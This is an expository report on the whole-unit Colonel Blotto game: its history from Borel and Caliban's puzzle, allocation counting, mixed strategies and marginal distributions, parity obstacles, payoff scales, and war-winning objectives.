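# The Colonel Blotto game with whole units: strategies, payoff, and the existence and value of mixed equilibria

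## The Colonel Blotto game and the terms used to analyse it

The Colonel Blotto game is one of the oldest problems in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each hold a fixed number of units and secretly divide them among several battlefields. Whoever sends more units to a battlefield wins it.

In a small case, player A has 3 units, player B has 2, and there are two battlefields. A sends 2 units to the first battlefield and 1 to the second, written (2,1), while B sends one unit to each, (1,1). On the first battlefield, A's 2 units beat B's 1, which scores +1 for A. On the second, 1 meets 1, and a tie scores 0. A's payoff is the average of the two scores, 1/2, and B's payoff is −1/2. If B had chosen (0,2) instead, A would have won the first battlefield and lost the second, and both payoffs would have been 0. B therefore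 does better here by leaving a battlefield empty, provided that A does not anticipate it.

Both players know both budgets and the number of battlefields. Each player picks an allocation, which is an ordered list of whole numbers, one per battlefield, that add up to exactly that player's budget. A player may assign zero units to a battlefield but may not hold units in reserve. Neither player sees the other's list before committing to one. On each battlefield the larger number wins, and equal numbers tie. A player's payoff is the average over all battlefields of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The margin of victory doesn't affect the payoff. Three units against zero win as much as one against zero, so the two extra units could have been more useful on another battlefield.

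Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, writes this game as B(A,B;K). The first B stands for Blotto, the A and B in brackets are the two players' budgets, and K is the number of battlefields. A and B also name the players, and player A's budget is at least as large as player B's. The opening example is therefore B(3,2;2).

### Where the game came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in a short note of 1921. According to *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020), Borel introduced the versions with whole units and with a divisible resource but solved neither in general, and the note was the first work in game theory to describe pure and mixed strategies. Borel presented the game as among the simplest "for which the manners of playing form a doubly infinite continuum". This description fits the game with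 three battlefields and a divisible resource, where a player chooses two of the amounts and the budget fixes the third. For some years, Borel doubted that games with many strategies always have a solution. An English translation of the note appeared only in 1953, in volume 21 of *Econometrica*.

Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, described a game in which "Colonel Blotto and the enemy" attack a number of hills at the same moment, with forces that each side can divide as finely as it likes. Each hill has its own value, which goes to the side with the larger force there. They solved the game for two hills with any forces and any values, and for three or more hills in certain cases where the two sides are equally strong.

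Later writers often credit this memorandum with the name, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) do in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers, but the name is older. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced it to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who already wrote of the colonel as someone the reader should know, and from there to a puzzle book by Hubert Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban". Grometstein and Shoham date the book to 1933, the chess historian Edward Winter to 1932, and Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, to 1924. In Phillips's puzzle, three hostile units occupy four mountain fortresses, nobody knows how they are spread, and Blotto has four units to send against them. Phillips also gave credit for the number of enemy units overcome, which the modern game does not. Otherwise his puzzle is B(4,3;4), so the game had whole units from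 the start.

Researchers have since used the game to model elections, in which parties divide money among winner-take-all districts, and network security, in which a defender and an attacker divide computing resources among the same websites. The game has also remained in use as a model of war. *Some blotto games* (Blackett, 1954) considers commanders who must commit forces to different fronts before they have a clear picture of the enemy's deployment. Applied versions tend to change the rules. In *Blotto Politics* (Washburn, 2013), for example, American states carry unequal numbers of electoral votes, one party may have a head start in a state, and only a majority matters.

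### The vocabulary, by way of matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which secrecy matters, and analysing it takes nearly all the terms used to analyse Blotto. Two players each hide a penny under one hand, heads or tails up, and then lift their hands together. If the coins match, the first player takes the second player's penny; otherwise, the second player takes the first player's.

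The moves are simultaneous in the sense that neither player learns the other's choice in time to react to it. One player could still set a coin an hour before the other. A pure strategy is a course of action that leaves nothing to chance, such as "always show heads", and each player has two of them in this coin game. In Blotto a pure strategy is an allocation, and even modest budgets give a player a great many.

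A payoff is the number that measures how well a player has done. A payoff matrix is the table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies, with one player's choices as rows and the other's as columns. For matching pennies, the first player's payoffs are:

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| First shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Blotto is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Each battlefield that A wins is one that B loses, so the table does not need separate entries for the second player.

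A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that does at least as well against it as any other. Against heads, the first player's best response is heads and the second player's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells of the table one player loses a penny and would have won by turning the coin over.

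The solution is to let the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as "heads with probability 0.7, tails with probability 0.3". The player draws a pure strategy from this distribution and plays it. A pure strategy is the special case in which one option has probability 1. Randomising makes the result uncertain, so the players judge it by the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

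Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). The first player gets +1 in that event and −1 otherwise, and the expected payoff works out to

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p = 1/2, the first factor is zero, so the first player expects 0 whatever the second player does. Likewise, if q = 1/2, the second player expects 0 whatever the first player does. So when both players show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing alone, and this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one. If the second player showed heads more than half the time, the first player's best response would be to show heads every time, but the second player's best response to that is to show tails every time. The same argument rules out the second player favouring tails, and the first player favouring either side.

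When the second player mixes evenly, every strategy gives the first player the same expected payoff, so the first player gains nothing by mixing evenly too. The reason to mix evenly is that the opponent could notice an uneven mix and exploit it. A first player who shows heads with probability 0.7 has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 against an opponent who always shows tails. With even odds, the worst case is 0. Grometstein and Shoham call a mixed strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's best counter its rating.

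An optimal strategy is one with the best possible rating. In a finite zero-sum game, where each player has finitely many pure strategies, one player's best rating is minus the other's. The first player's best rating is the value of the game, and it is also the first player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has value 0, so it is a fair game. In Blotto, the value refers to A's payoff. An optimal strategy for A guarantees A an expected payoff of at least the value, whatever B does, and an optimal strategy for B guarantees that A's expected payoff is no more than the value.

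The optimal strategy guarantees only an average payoff, so a perfect player of matching pennies still loses half the rounds in expectation. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy, provided the outcome of the draw stays secret. A player could announce that they are tossing a fair coin without helping the opponent, but if they announced a fixed choice, the opponent could win every round. Paarporn and Marden make the same point about Blotto, where any adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

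In B(3,2;2), for example, if A plays (2,1), B's best response is (0,2), which holds A to 0. But against (0,2), A can switch to (1,2), winning the first battlefield and tying the second for a payoff of 1/2. B then does best with (2,0), which holds A to 0 again, so A returns to (2,1) for 1/2 and the cycle repeats. This is matching pennies with different payoffs. B decides which battlefield gets both units, and A, in effect, guesses which one it is. A right guess gives A 1/2 and a wrong one gives 0. The extra unit gives A an advantage, but A still has to guess.

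### Whole units and divisible resources

Borel's game has two similar versions that behave differently. In the discrete game, the subject of this report, units are indivisible and every battlefield receives a whole number of them. In the continuous game, which Gross and Wagner studied, a player may send any fraction of the budget to any battlefield. The discrete game fits resources such as soldiers, patrol ships and campaign workers, while money can be treated as continuous for most purposes.

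Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a short argument that the continuous game has no equilibrium in pure strategies when budgets are equal and there are more than two equally valuable battlefields. If one player fixes an allocation, the other can copy it but give up one battlefield where the first has spent something, spread the amount saved over all the rest, and win every one of those. For example, if both players have 3 units and there are three battlefields, (0, 1.5, 1.5) loses one battlefield to (1, 1, 1) and wins the other two.

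With whole units, no reply beats (1,1,1) on two battlefields, because that takes 2 units on each, or 4 in total, and the opponent has only 3. The opponent's best payoff is 0, for example with (2,1,0), which wins one battlefield, ties one and loses one. So when both players choose (1,1,1), neither gains by changing alone, and B(3,3;3) has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, unlike the continuous version of the game.

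The exception disappears when both budgets rise to 6, because every allocation can then be beaten. For example, (3,3,0) beats (2,2,2) on two of the three battlefields. In general, any allocation puts at least 2 units on some battlefield, and the opponent can abandon that battlefield and use the 2 units saved to outnumber the player by one on each of the others. With equal budgets of 6 or more, optimal play therefore has to involve chance, as it does in the continuous game.

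The two versions also differ in how a player should randomise. In the continuous version, Gross and Wagner gave a geometric method for three hills of equal value and two equal forces. Blotto inscribes a circle in an equilateral triangle, raises a hemisphere on the circle, picks a point at random on the hemisphere's surface, and projects it straight down onto the triangle. The distances from the projected point to the three sides give the proportions in which to split the force. The amount sent to each hill is then uniformly distributed between zero and two thirds of the force. This mixed strategy, which ranges over infinitely many allocations, is optimal.

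A player with 10 whole units cannot follow the hemisphere strategy, because the point might call for 4.1, 3.7 and 2.2 units, and rounding these changes the probabilities on which the guarantee rests. Whole units also make ties common, while two players who both use the hemisphere strategy will almost never send exactly the same amount to a hill. A player can even aim for ties, as A does with (1,2) against B's (0,2).

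Partly for these reasons, the continuous game is better understood than the whole-unit game. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, found optimal strategies for every whole-unit game with equal budgets. For unequal budgets, the known formulas cover many combinations of A, B and K. Dziubiński's 2025 paper added a large share of them, but it still lists combinations with three or more battlefields for which nobody had found a formula.

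## Dividing whole units among battlefields

The strategy set of a player with budget X, where X is A or B, contains every possible allocation of those X units. In B(3,2;2), player A has four allocations, (3,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (0,3), and player B has three, (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2). Order matters because the battlefields are separate places, so (2,1) and (1,2) can earn different payoffs against the same opposing allocation. The payoff matrix for this game has only 12 cells and can be filled in by hand, but this quickly becomes impractical for larger games.

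### Counting the allocations

A standard counting trick, known as stars and bars, gives the size of the strategy set. Draw the units as a row of stars and put K − 1 bars among them to mark where one battlefield ends and the next begins. With 7 units and three battlefields, the allocation (2,0,5) becomes

★★ | | ★★★★★

The two bars stand side by side because the middle battlefield gets nothing. Each allocation corresponds to exactly one such row and each row to exactly one allocation, so it is enough to count rows. A row has X + K − 1 positions, and the choice of which K − 1 of them hold bars settles everything else. The number of allocations is therefore

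C(X + K − 1, K − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

For 7 units on three battlefields, the row has 9 positions, 2 of them for bars, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 allocations. According to Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski's *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), Borel's 1921 note considered a game of this size. Of the 36 allocations, 21 leave at least one battlefield empty. If every battlefield had to receive at least one unit, only 4 units would be left to distribute freely, giving C(6,2) = 15 allocations.

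Adding battlefields increases the number of allocations much faster than adding units does. A player with 120 units has 7,381 allocations on three battlefields and 234,531,275 on six. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein used the six-battlefield game in an experiment. If both players have 120 units, its payoff matrix has about 55 million billion cells. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, give the same formula for the count and point out that the matrix can be exponentially large, although some algorithms find an equilibrium without writing it out.

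### Why players spend the whole budget

Players may not hold units in reserve, but this restriction makes no difference, even for a player with units to spare.

Suppose a player adds a leftover unit to some battlefield. A loss there stays a loss or becomes a tie, a tie becomes a win, and a win stays a win. The other battlefields don't change, so the payoff is at least as high as before, whatever the opponent has done. The player can repeat this step until no units remain. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same argument for the continuous game, where the rules only set an upper limit on how many resources a player uses.

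The argument carries over to mixed strategies, since a player can add the unused units to each allocation in the mix. It also applies when the opponent holds units back: if A has a mixed strategy that guarantees some payoff against (0,2), the same strategy does at least as well against (0,1). Allowing reserves would therefore not change either player's best guarantee, but it would add strategies. A reserve works like an extra battlefield that never scores, so A would have C(5,2) = 10 options in B(3,2;2) instead of 4.

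All this depends on unspent units being worthless. If sending a unit lowers a player's payoff, holding some back can make sense, and the extra battlefield matters. Pollatos and Kontogiannis cite a 2025 result by Kaźmierowski that reduces this version of the game to an ordinary zero-sum Blotto game with one additional battlefield.

A player can use every unit and still allocate them poorly. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski compare (120,0,0,0,0,0) with (115,1,1,1,1,1) when both players have 120 units. The second allocation never does worse than the first, and it does better against some opponents. Moving 5 units away from the first battlefield matters there only if the opponent sent at least 115 units to it. Such an opponent has at most 5 units for the other five battlefields, so placing one unit on each is enough to make up the loss.

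### Mixing whole allocations

The probabilities in a mixed strategy sum to 1, so a player's possible mixed strategies form a simplex, a family of shapes that includes the line segment, the triangle and the tetrahedron. In B(3,2;2), player B has three allocations, so the simplex is a triangle. Each corner is a pure strategy, the points along an edge mix two allocations, and the centre gives each allocation probability 1/3. Player A has four allocations, so the simplex is a tetrahedron.

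For 120 units on six battlefields, the simplex of mixed strategies has 234,531,274 dimensions, but some useful strategies in it are simple. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski describe one that mixes 41 allocations with equal probability, starting with (0,40,0,40,0,40) and (1,39,1,39,1,39) and ending with (40,0,40,0,40,0). It is optimal when both players have 120 units.

A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete allocation at random. Randomising separately on each battlefield can violate the budget. Suppose B has 2 units to divide between two battlefields and plays (2,0) or (0,2) with equal probability. Each battlefield then gets 0 or 2 units with equal probability. If B instead tossed a separate coin for each battlefield, B would need 4 units a quarter of the time and would send none another quarter of the time. Only the remaining half of the tosses would produce an allocation that uses exactly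 2 units.

Bichler and Ghosh note that the same problem arises generally when players draw independently for each battlefield. A player's spending can match the budget on average and still sometimes exceed it. If the total never exceeds the budget and equals it on average, then it must equal the budget in every allocation, because no overshoot can balance a shortfall. So a player who sends more than usual to one battlefield must send less elsewhere in the same allocation.

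### Marginal distributions

The marginal distribution of a mixed strategy on a given battlefield is the list of probabilities with which it sends 0, 1, 2 and so on units there. The probability of each number is the sum of the probabilities of the allocations that send that number to the battlefield. If B plays (2,0) with probability 1/2, (1,1) with probability 1/3 and (0,2) with probability 1/6, the first battlefield receives 2 units with probability 1/2, 1 unit with probability 1/3 and none with probability 1/6. The second battlefield receives none with probability 1/2, 1 unit with probability 1/3 and 2 units with probability 1/6.

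With two battlefields, one marginal distribution determines the entire mixed strategy, because whatever doesn't go to the first battlefield goes to the second. With three or more, different mixed strategies can share all their marginal distributions. Take 3 units on three battlefields. A player can choose at random among

(0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1),

or among

(0,2,1), (2,1,0) and (1,0,2).

The two mixtures share no allocation, but under both, every battlefield receives 0, 1 or 2 units with probability 1/3 each.

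Mixed strategies with the same marginal distributions also do equally well against any opponent. The result on a battlefield depends only on the two numbers of units sent there, and the payoff is an average over battlefields, so the expected payoff depends on a mixed strategy only through its marginal distributions. Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues use this in *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016) to shrink the problem. They replace each mixed strategy with a table of the probabilities that it sends each possible number of units to each battlefield. The table has K(X + 1) entries, which for 120 units on six battlefields is 726 numbers instead of 234 million.

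Many tables correspond to no mixed strategy. The tables that do correspond to one form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. A player who can produce both tables can produce the average by tossing a weighted coin to decide which mixed strategy to use. This set is difficult to describe. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) separates the construction of a strategy into choosing the marginal distributions and then finding a coupling, a joint distribution that has those marginals and respects the budget in every draw. Such a coupling may not exist for the chosen marginals.

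### When no allocation fits the marginals

The average numbers of units sent to the battlefields must add up to the budget. This condition is easy to check but not sufficient.

Suppose a player with 6 units wants to send either 1 or 3 units to each of three battlefields, with equal probability. The average is 2 units per battlefield, or 6 in total, but the actual total is always odd because it is the sum of three odd numbers. The player therefore can't use exactly 6 units, however they link the choices on different battlefields.

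Perchet and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with three variables that each take the value 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Their averages add up to 3/2, but their sum is always a whole number. The two examples are equivalent, because sending 1 or 3 units amounts to sending 1 unit plus 2 more if a coin lands heads. A total of 6 would therefore require 3/2 heads from three coin flips, which is impossible.

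Parity also limits how often a strategy can use odd numbers. Any allocation of 6 units to three battlefields contains either no odd numbers or two of them, so the probability of sending an odd number, summed over the three battlefields, is at most 2. The player who wanted only odd numbers needed a sum of 3. With an odd budget, at least one battlefield must receive an odd number, so the sum is at least 1. Dziubiński uses this lower bound to solve some games in which the weaker player has an odd budget.

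The obstacle matters because many optimal strategies favour numbers of one parity. Hart determined exactly when it applies in two important cases, where the budget X is a multiple of K and the player wants the same marginal distribution on every battlefield. A player can spread the probability evenly over the odd numbers from 1 to 2X/K − 1 if and only if X and K are both even or both odd, and over the even numbers from 0 to 2X/K if and only if X is even. These conditions are necessary because the sum of K odd numbers has the same parity as K, and the sum of even numbers is even. Proving that they are sufficient requires a construction, which can be very short for small games. With 9 units on three battlefields, choosing (1,3,5), (3,5,1) or (5,1,3) with equal probability spreads the probability evenly over 1, 3 and 5 on each battlefield. Subtracting one unit everywhere gives (0,2,4), (2,4,0)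 and (4,0,2), which do the same for 0, 2 and 4 with 6 units.

A player with 6 units can also give all the numbers from 0 to 4 equal probability, but this takes a more complicated mixture. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski give probability 1/10 to each of (2,2,2), the three orderings of (3,3,0) and the three orderings of (4,1,1), and probability 1/20 to each of the six orderings of (4,2,0). Each number then comes up on any battlefield with probability 1/5. Odd numbers appear only in pairs because the total is even.

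Parity aside, a distribution can also be impossible to carry out because it calls for more units than the player has, even when its average is correct. For example, a player with 2 units on three battlefields might want to send 4 units to each battlefield with probability 1/6 and none otherwise, which averages the correct 2/3 of a unit per battlefield.

### Ignoring the order

The example with 6 units treated (4,2,0) and its rearrangements alike. An unordered allocation, written ⟨4,2,0⟩, records only the sizes of the parts and leaves open which battlefield gets which. The 36 allocations of 7 units to three battlefields reduce to eight unordered ones:

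| Unordered allocation | Orderings |
|---|---|
| ⟨7,0,0⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨6,1,0⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨5,2,0⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨4,3,0⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨5,1,1⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨4,2,1⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨3,3,1⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨3,2,2⟩ | 3 |

An allocation of three different numbers has 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orderings, and one with a repeated number has 3. There is no simple formula for the number of unordered allocations, but one can count separately those with an empty battlefield and those without. The table has four of each. The first four are the ways to divide 7 units between two battlefields, ignoring order, and the other four are the ways to divide the 4 units that remain after every battlefield has received one. Repeating this step reduces any case to trivial ones. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski used an equivalent recursion to count 436,140 unordered allocations of 120 units to six battlefields, about one for every 538 ordered ones.

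A player loses nothing by ignoring order in this way. Instead of playing a fixed allocation, the player can play each of its K! orderings with probability 1/K!. For a mixed strategy, the player draws an allocation from it and then shuffles the numbers at random. The resulting strategy is symmetric across battlefields, meaning that relabelling the battlefields leaves it unchanged, so every battlefield has the same marginal distribution. For (4,1,1), each battlefield gets 4 units with probability 1/3 and 1 unit with probability 2/3.

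Shuffling never lowers the expected payoff that a mixed strategy guarantees. Suppose a mixed strategy guarantees at least g. Relabelling the battlefields gives another strategy that guarantees at least g, because all battlefields count equally and the opponent's strategy set is the same under any labelling. The shuffled strategy is a mixture of these relabelled strategies, so it also guarantees at least g.

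Shuffling can help a great deal, though. In B(3,3;3), a player who always plays (2,1,0) loses two of the three battlefields to (0,2,1), for a payoff of −1/3. If the player shuffles the order, every battlefield gets 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability. The expected payoff is then 0 against (1,1,1), 0 against any ordering of (2,1,0) and 1/9 against any ordering of (3,0,0), so the worst case rises from −1/3 to 0. The three cyclic shifts (2,1,0), (1,0,2) and (0,2,1) are enough, because they produce the same marginal distributions as all six orderings. On six battlefields, cyclic shifts reduce the number of orderings needed from 720 to 6.

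Because of this, one can look for optimal strategies among unordered allocations alone. Hart does this with the Colonel Lotto game, in which players choose unordered allocations whose parts are then matched at random. In *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński extend the idea to other contests over several equally valuable battlefields and find that it cuts the number of strategies by an exponential factor. The battlefields must be equally valuable because, if one were worth more than the rest, shuffling would usually send the largest force to a less valuable one.

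## The payoff: battlefields won minus battlefields lost, averaged

Once both players have committed their allocations, the payoff condenses the K separate results into one number. Dziubiński writes A's payoff as

h(x, y) = (1/K) Σ sign(x_i − y_i),

where x is A's allocation, y is B's, and the sum runs over the battlefields i = 1, ..., K. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. B's payoff is −h(x, y). If A sends (4,2,1) and B sends (3,0,2), A wins two battlefields and loses one, and h = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

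The payoff h ranges from −1, if A loses every battlefield, to 1, if A wins every battlefield, in steps of 1/K because wins minus losses is a whole number. The budgets rule out some of these values. To win everywhere, A needs at least one more unit than B on each battlefield, so A's budget must exceed B's by at least K. A can never lose everywhere, because its budget is at least as large as B's, so if it has fewer units on one battlefield, it has more on another. If A loses any battlefield, it therefore also wins one, and h is at least −(K − 2)/K. In B(3,2;2), h is at least 0 and cannot be 1, because A has only one extra unit, so the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1/2.

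Equivalently, if we pick one of the K battlefields uniformly at random, h is the probability that A won it minus the probability that B did.

### Other ways of keeping score

Some authors use other scales. According to *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024), the payoff in the original formulation was the number of battlefields won minus the number lost, not divided by K. Others count a win as 1 and a tie as 1/2, and Bichler and Ghosh measure the share of the total value that a player wins.

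Suppose A wins w battlefields, ties t and loses l, so that w + t + l = K. Substituting t = K − w − l into the count of wins plus half of ties gives

w + t/2 = (K + w − l)/2 = K(1 + h)/2.

The count therefore rises by K/2 whenever h rises by 1. The scales convert as follows:

| Score | Win | Tie | Loss | Range | In terms of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign payoff | 1/K | 0 | −1/K | −1 to 1 | h |
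| Wins minus losses | 1 | 0 | −1 | −K to K | Kh |
| Wins plus half of ties | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to K | K(1 + h)/2 |
| Share of battlefields | 1/K | 1/(2K) | 0 | 0 to 1 | (1 + h)/2 |

An expected payoff of 1/4 on four battlefields, for example, means that A wins one more battlefield than B on average, or 2.5 of the four if a tie counts as half a win.

All four scores rank outcomes in the same order. Because each is h multiplied by a positive constant, plus or minus another constant, they also rank gambles in the same order, which matters when players randomise. A nonlinear rescaling, such as cubing h, can preserve the order of outcomes but change the order of gambles. On four battlefields, a certain h of 1/4 and an even chance of 1/2 or 0 have the same expected h, but the expected cube of h is 1/64 for the certain result and 1/16 for the gamble.

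If each player instead scores the number of battlefields won plus half the number tied, the two scores add up to K rather than 0, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting K/2 from both scores makes them sum to zero without changing either player's best responses, so results about one kind of game carry over to the other.

### The payoff matrix of B(3,2;2)

With four allocations for A and three for B, the payoffs to A are:

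| A's allocation | B: (2,0) | B: (1,1) | B: (0,2) | Weakly dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | (2,1) |
| (2,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | none |
| (1,2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
| (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | (1,2) |

A wins exactly one battlefield in every cell. A ties on the other where the entry is 1/2 and loses it where the entry is 0.

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better against at least one opposing strategy. (2,1) weakly dominates (3,0): both earn 1/2 against (2,0) and 0 against (0,2), but against (1,1), (2,1) earns 1/2 and (3,0) earns 0. Against (1,1), moving the third unit from the first battlefield to the second turns a loss on the second into a tie and still wins the first. Against (2,0), the move turns the win on the first battlefield into a tie and the tie on the second into a win, so the payoff stays the same. By symmetry, (1,2)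 weakly dominates (0,3).

B has no dominated allocation at first. B wants the entries to be small, and (1,1) is the only allocation that holds both (3,0) and (0,3) to 0. If A gives those two up, however, (1,1) concedes 1/2 whatever A does, while (2,0) and (0,2) each concede 1/2 against one of A's remaining allocations and 0 against the other. Both of them now weakly dominate (1,1). Deleting it leaves a two-by-two game:

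| | B: (2,0) | B: (0,2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (2,1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| A: (1,2) | 0 | 1/2 |

This is the guessing game from the earlier best-response cycle, and its value is 1/4. Deleting weakly dominated strategies never changes the value of a finite zero-sum game, but it can remove optimal strategies. For example, A also secures 1/4 by playing all four original allocations with equal probability.

### From allocations to marginal distributions

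Suppose A draws allocation x with probability ξ(x) and B draws y with probability ζ(y). The players draw independently, so the pair (x, y) comes up with probability ξ(x)ζ(y), and A's expected payoff is

h(ξ, ζ) = Σ_x Σ_y ξ(x) ζ(y) h(x, y).

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in A's probabilities when B's are fixed, and linear in B's when A's are fixed. If A plays each of two strategies with probability 1/2, the expected payoff against any given strategy of B's is halfway between the payoffs of the two. Some pure strategy is therefore always among the best responses to a mixed strategy, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

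Written this way, the sum has a term for every pair of allocations, but it shrinks considerably. Replace h(x, y) by its definition and take the sum over battlefields outside:

h(ξ, ζ) = (1/K) Σ_i [ Σ_x Σ_y ξ(x) ζ(y) sign(x_i − y_i) ].

For a given battlefield i, the sign depends only on x_i and y_i. So one can group together all of A's allocations that send s units to battlefield i. Their probabilities add up to p_i(s), the marginal probability that A sends s units there. Doing the same for B, with marginal probabilities q_i(t), gives

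h(ξ, ζ) = (1/K) Σ_i Σ_s Σ_t p_i(s) q_i(t) sign(s − t).

The probabilities of whole allocations have dropped out, and only the marginals remain. The expression is bilinear in these too.

This makes it easy to work out how good each number of units is. If B's number on battlefield i is the random quantity Y_i, sending s units there earns A an expected score of

g_i(s) = P(Y_i < s) − P(Y_i > s).

Take the mixed strategy for B used earlier, (2,0) with probability 1/2, (1,1) with probability 1/3 and (0,2) with probability 1/6. The scores are:

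| Units A sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battlefield | −5/6 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second battlefield | −1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

A adds one entry from each row, with the units totalling 3, and divides by 2. The allocation (2,1) earns (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 5/12, (3,0) and (1,2) earn 1/4 each, and (0,3) earns 1/12. The best response is (2,1), as expected against an opponent who favours the first battlefield. The payoff matrix gives the same answers, but it grows much faster than the table of scores as the game gets larger.

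Small errors in the marginals also have small effects on the payoff. Bichler and Ghosh compare two mixed strategies by their cumulative probabilities, the chances of sending at most a given amount to a given battlefield. If these never differ by more than δ, switching from one strategy to the other changes the expected share of the total value by at most δ, and h by at most 2δ, whatever the opponent does.

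### Winning more battlefields than the rival

A player may care less about the number of battlefields won than about winning overall. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński consider two such objectives alongside the Blotto sum. Under "more than opponent", a player scores 1 for winning more battlefields than the rival, 0 for winning equally many and −1 for winning fewer. Under the "majoritarian" objective, a player scores 1 only for winning more than half of all battlefields, and −1 if the rival does so.

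These objectives depend on how results on different battlefields go together, which the marginals do not record. Suppose A has 6 units, B has 4, there are four battlefields, and A plays (3,3,0,0). Compare two mixed strategies for B, each of which tosses a fair coin between two allocations. The first uses (2,2,0,0) and (0,0,2,2), the second (2,0,2,0) and (0,2,0,2). Under both, every battlefield receives 2 units with probability 1/2 and none otherwise. A's results are:

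| B's allocation | Won | Tied | Lost | h | Does A win more than B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,0,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | yes |
| (0,0,2,2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no, equally many |
| (2,0,2,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | yes |
| (0,2,0,2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | yes |

The expected h is 1/4 against either mixed strategy, because the two have the same marginals. But A wins more battlefields than B only half the time against the first and every time against the second. The first is better for a B who wants to avoid losing the war, because it bunches the units so that B sometimes loses by two battlefields and sometimes ties. Under the stricter majoritarian objective, A gets 0 in all four rows, since A never wins more than two of the four battlefields.

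Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński describe the payoffs under both war-winning objectives as not bilinear. They must mean not bilinear in the battlefield-by-battlefield quantities, because the expected payoff of any finite two-player game is bilinear in the probabilities of whole allocations. The difference matters when computing a best response. In Blotto, a player can find one quickly from a table of scores like the one above. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński prove that under either war-winning objective, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a best response to every mixed strategy unless P = NP.

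In one classic case, the average payoff and the war-winning objectives are equivalent. *Two notes on the blotto game* describes the standard game as one in which two players with equal resources each try to win two of three battlefields. A player who wins two must lose the third, because the extra units used to win those two have to come from it. Otherwise, each player wins one battlefield and they tie on the other, or they tie on all three. Wins minus losses is therefore always 1, 0 or −1, and both war-winning objectives equal 3h. With four battlefields, a player can win three and lose one, so wins minus losses can be 2 and no longer matches the war-winning objectives.

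Elections raise the same problem, but with battlefields of unequal value. A candidate for the US presidency needs at least 270 electoral votes. A plan that secures 260 has a higher expected total than one with an even chance of 280 or 200, but only the second plan can win. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019) studies strategies that maximize the guaranteed probability of reaching a given score.

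In one example, a player with 4 units faces an opponent with 6 who also wins ties. Three battlefields are worth 5 points each, a fourth is worth 10, and the player wants at least 10 points. Playing (0,0,0,4) with probability 2/5, and (1,1,2,0), (1,2,1,0) and (2,1,1,0) with probability 1/5 each, succeeds with probability at least 2/5. If the opponent puts 4 units on the fourth battlefield, the first allocation fails, but the remaining 2 units can stop only one of the other three. If the opponent puts fewer than 4 there, the first allocation succeeds. A player limited to four equally likely allocations cannot guarantee a success probability above 1/4.

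### What a tie is worth

Scoring a tie as 0 splits the battlefield evenly. Behnezhad and colleagues instead award every tie to the second player, which can change the value of a small game. In B(3,2;2), each entry of 1/2 comes from one win and one tie. If B wins all ties, every entry becomes 0, and A's extra unit gives A no advantage. If A wins them, every 1/2 becomes 1, and the value of the game doubles. Under any of these rules, one player gains exactly what the other loses.

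That is no longer true if both players lose a tied battlefield. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, used this rule in a tournament with 120 units and six battlefields. Their participants were 4,605 students in 129 groups from 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business daily *Calcalist*. Each participant chose one allocation, played it against the others' allocations in the same tournament, and scored a point for every battlefield won.

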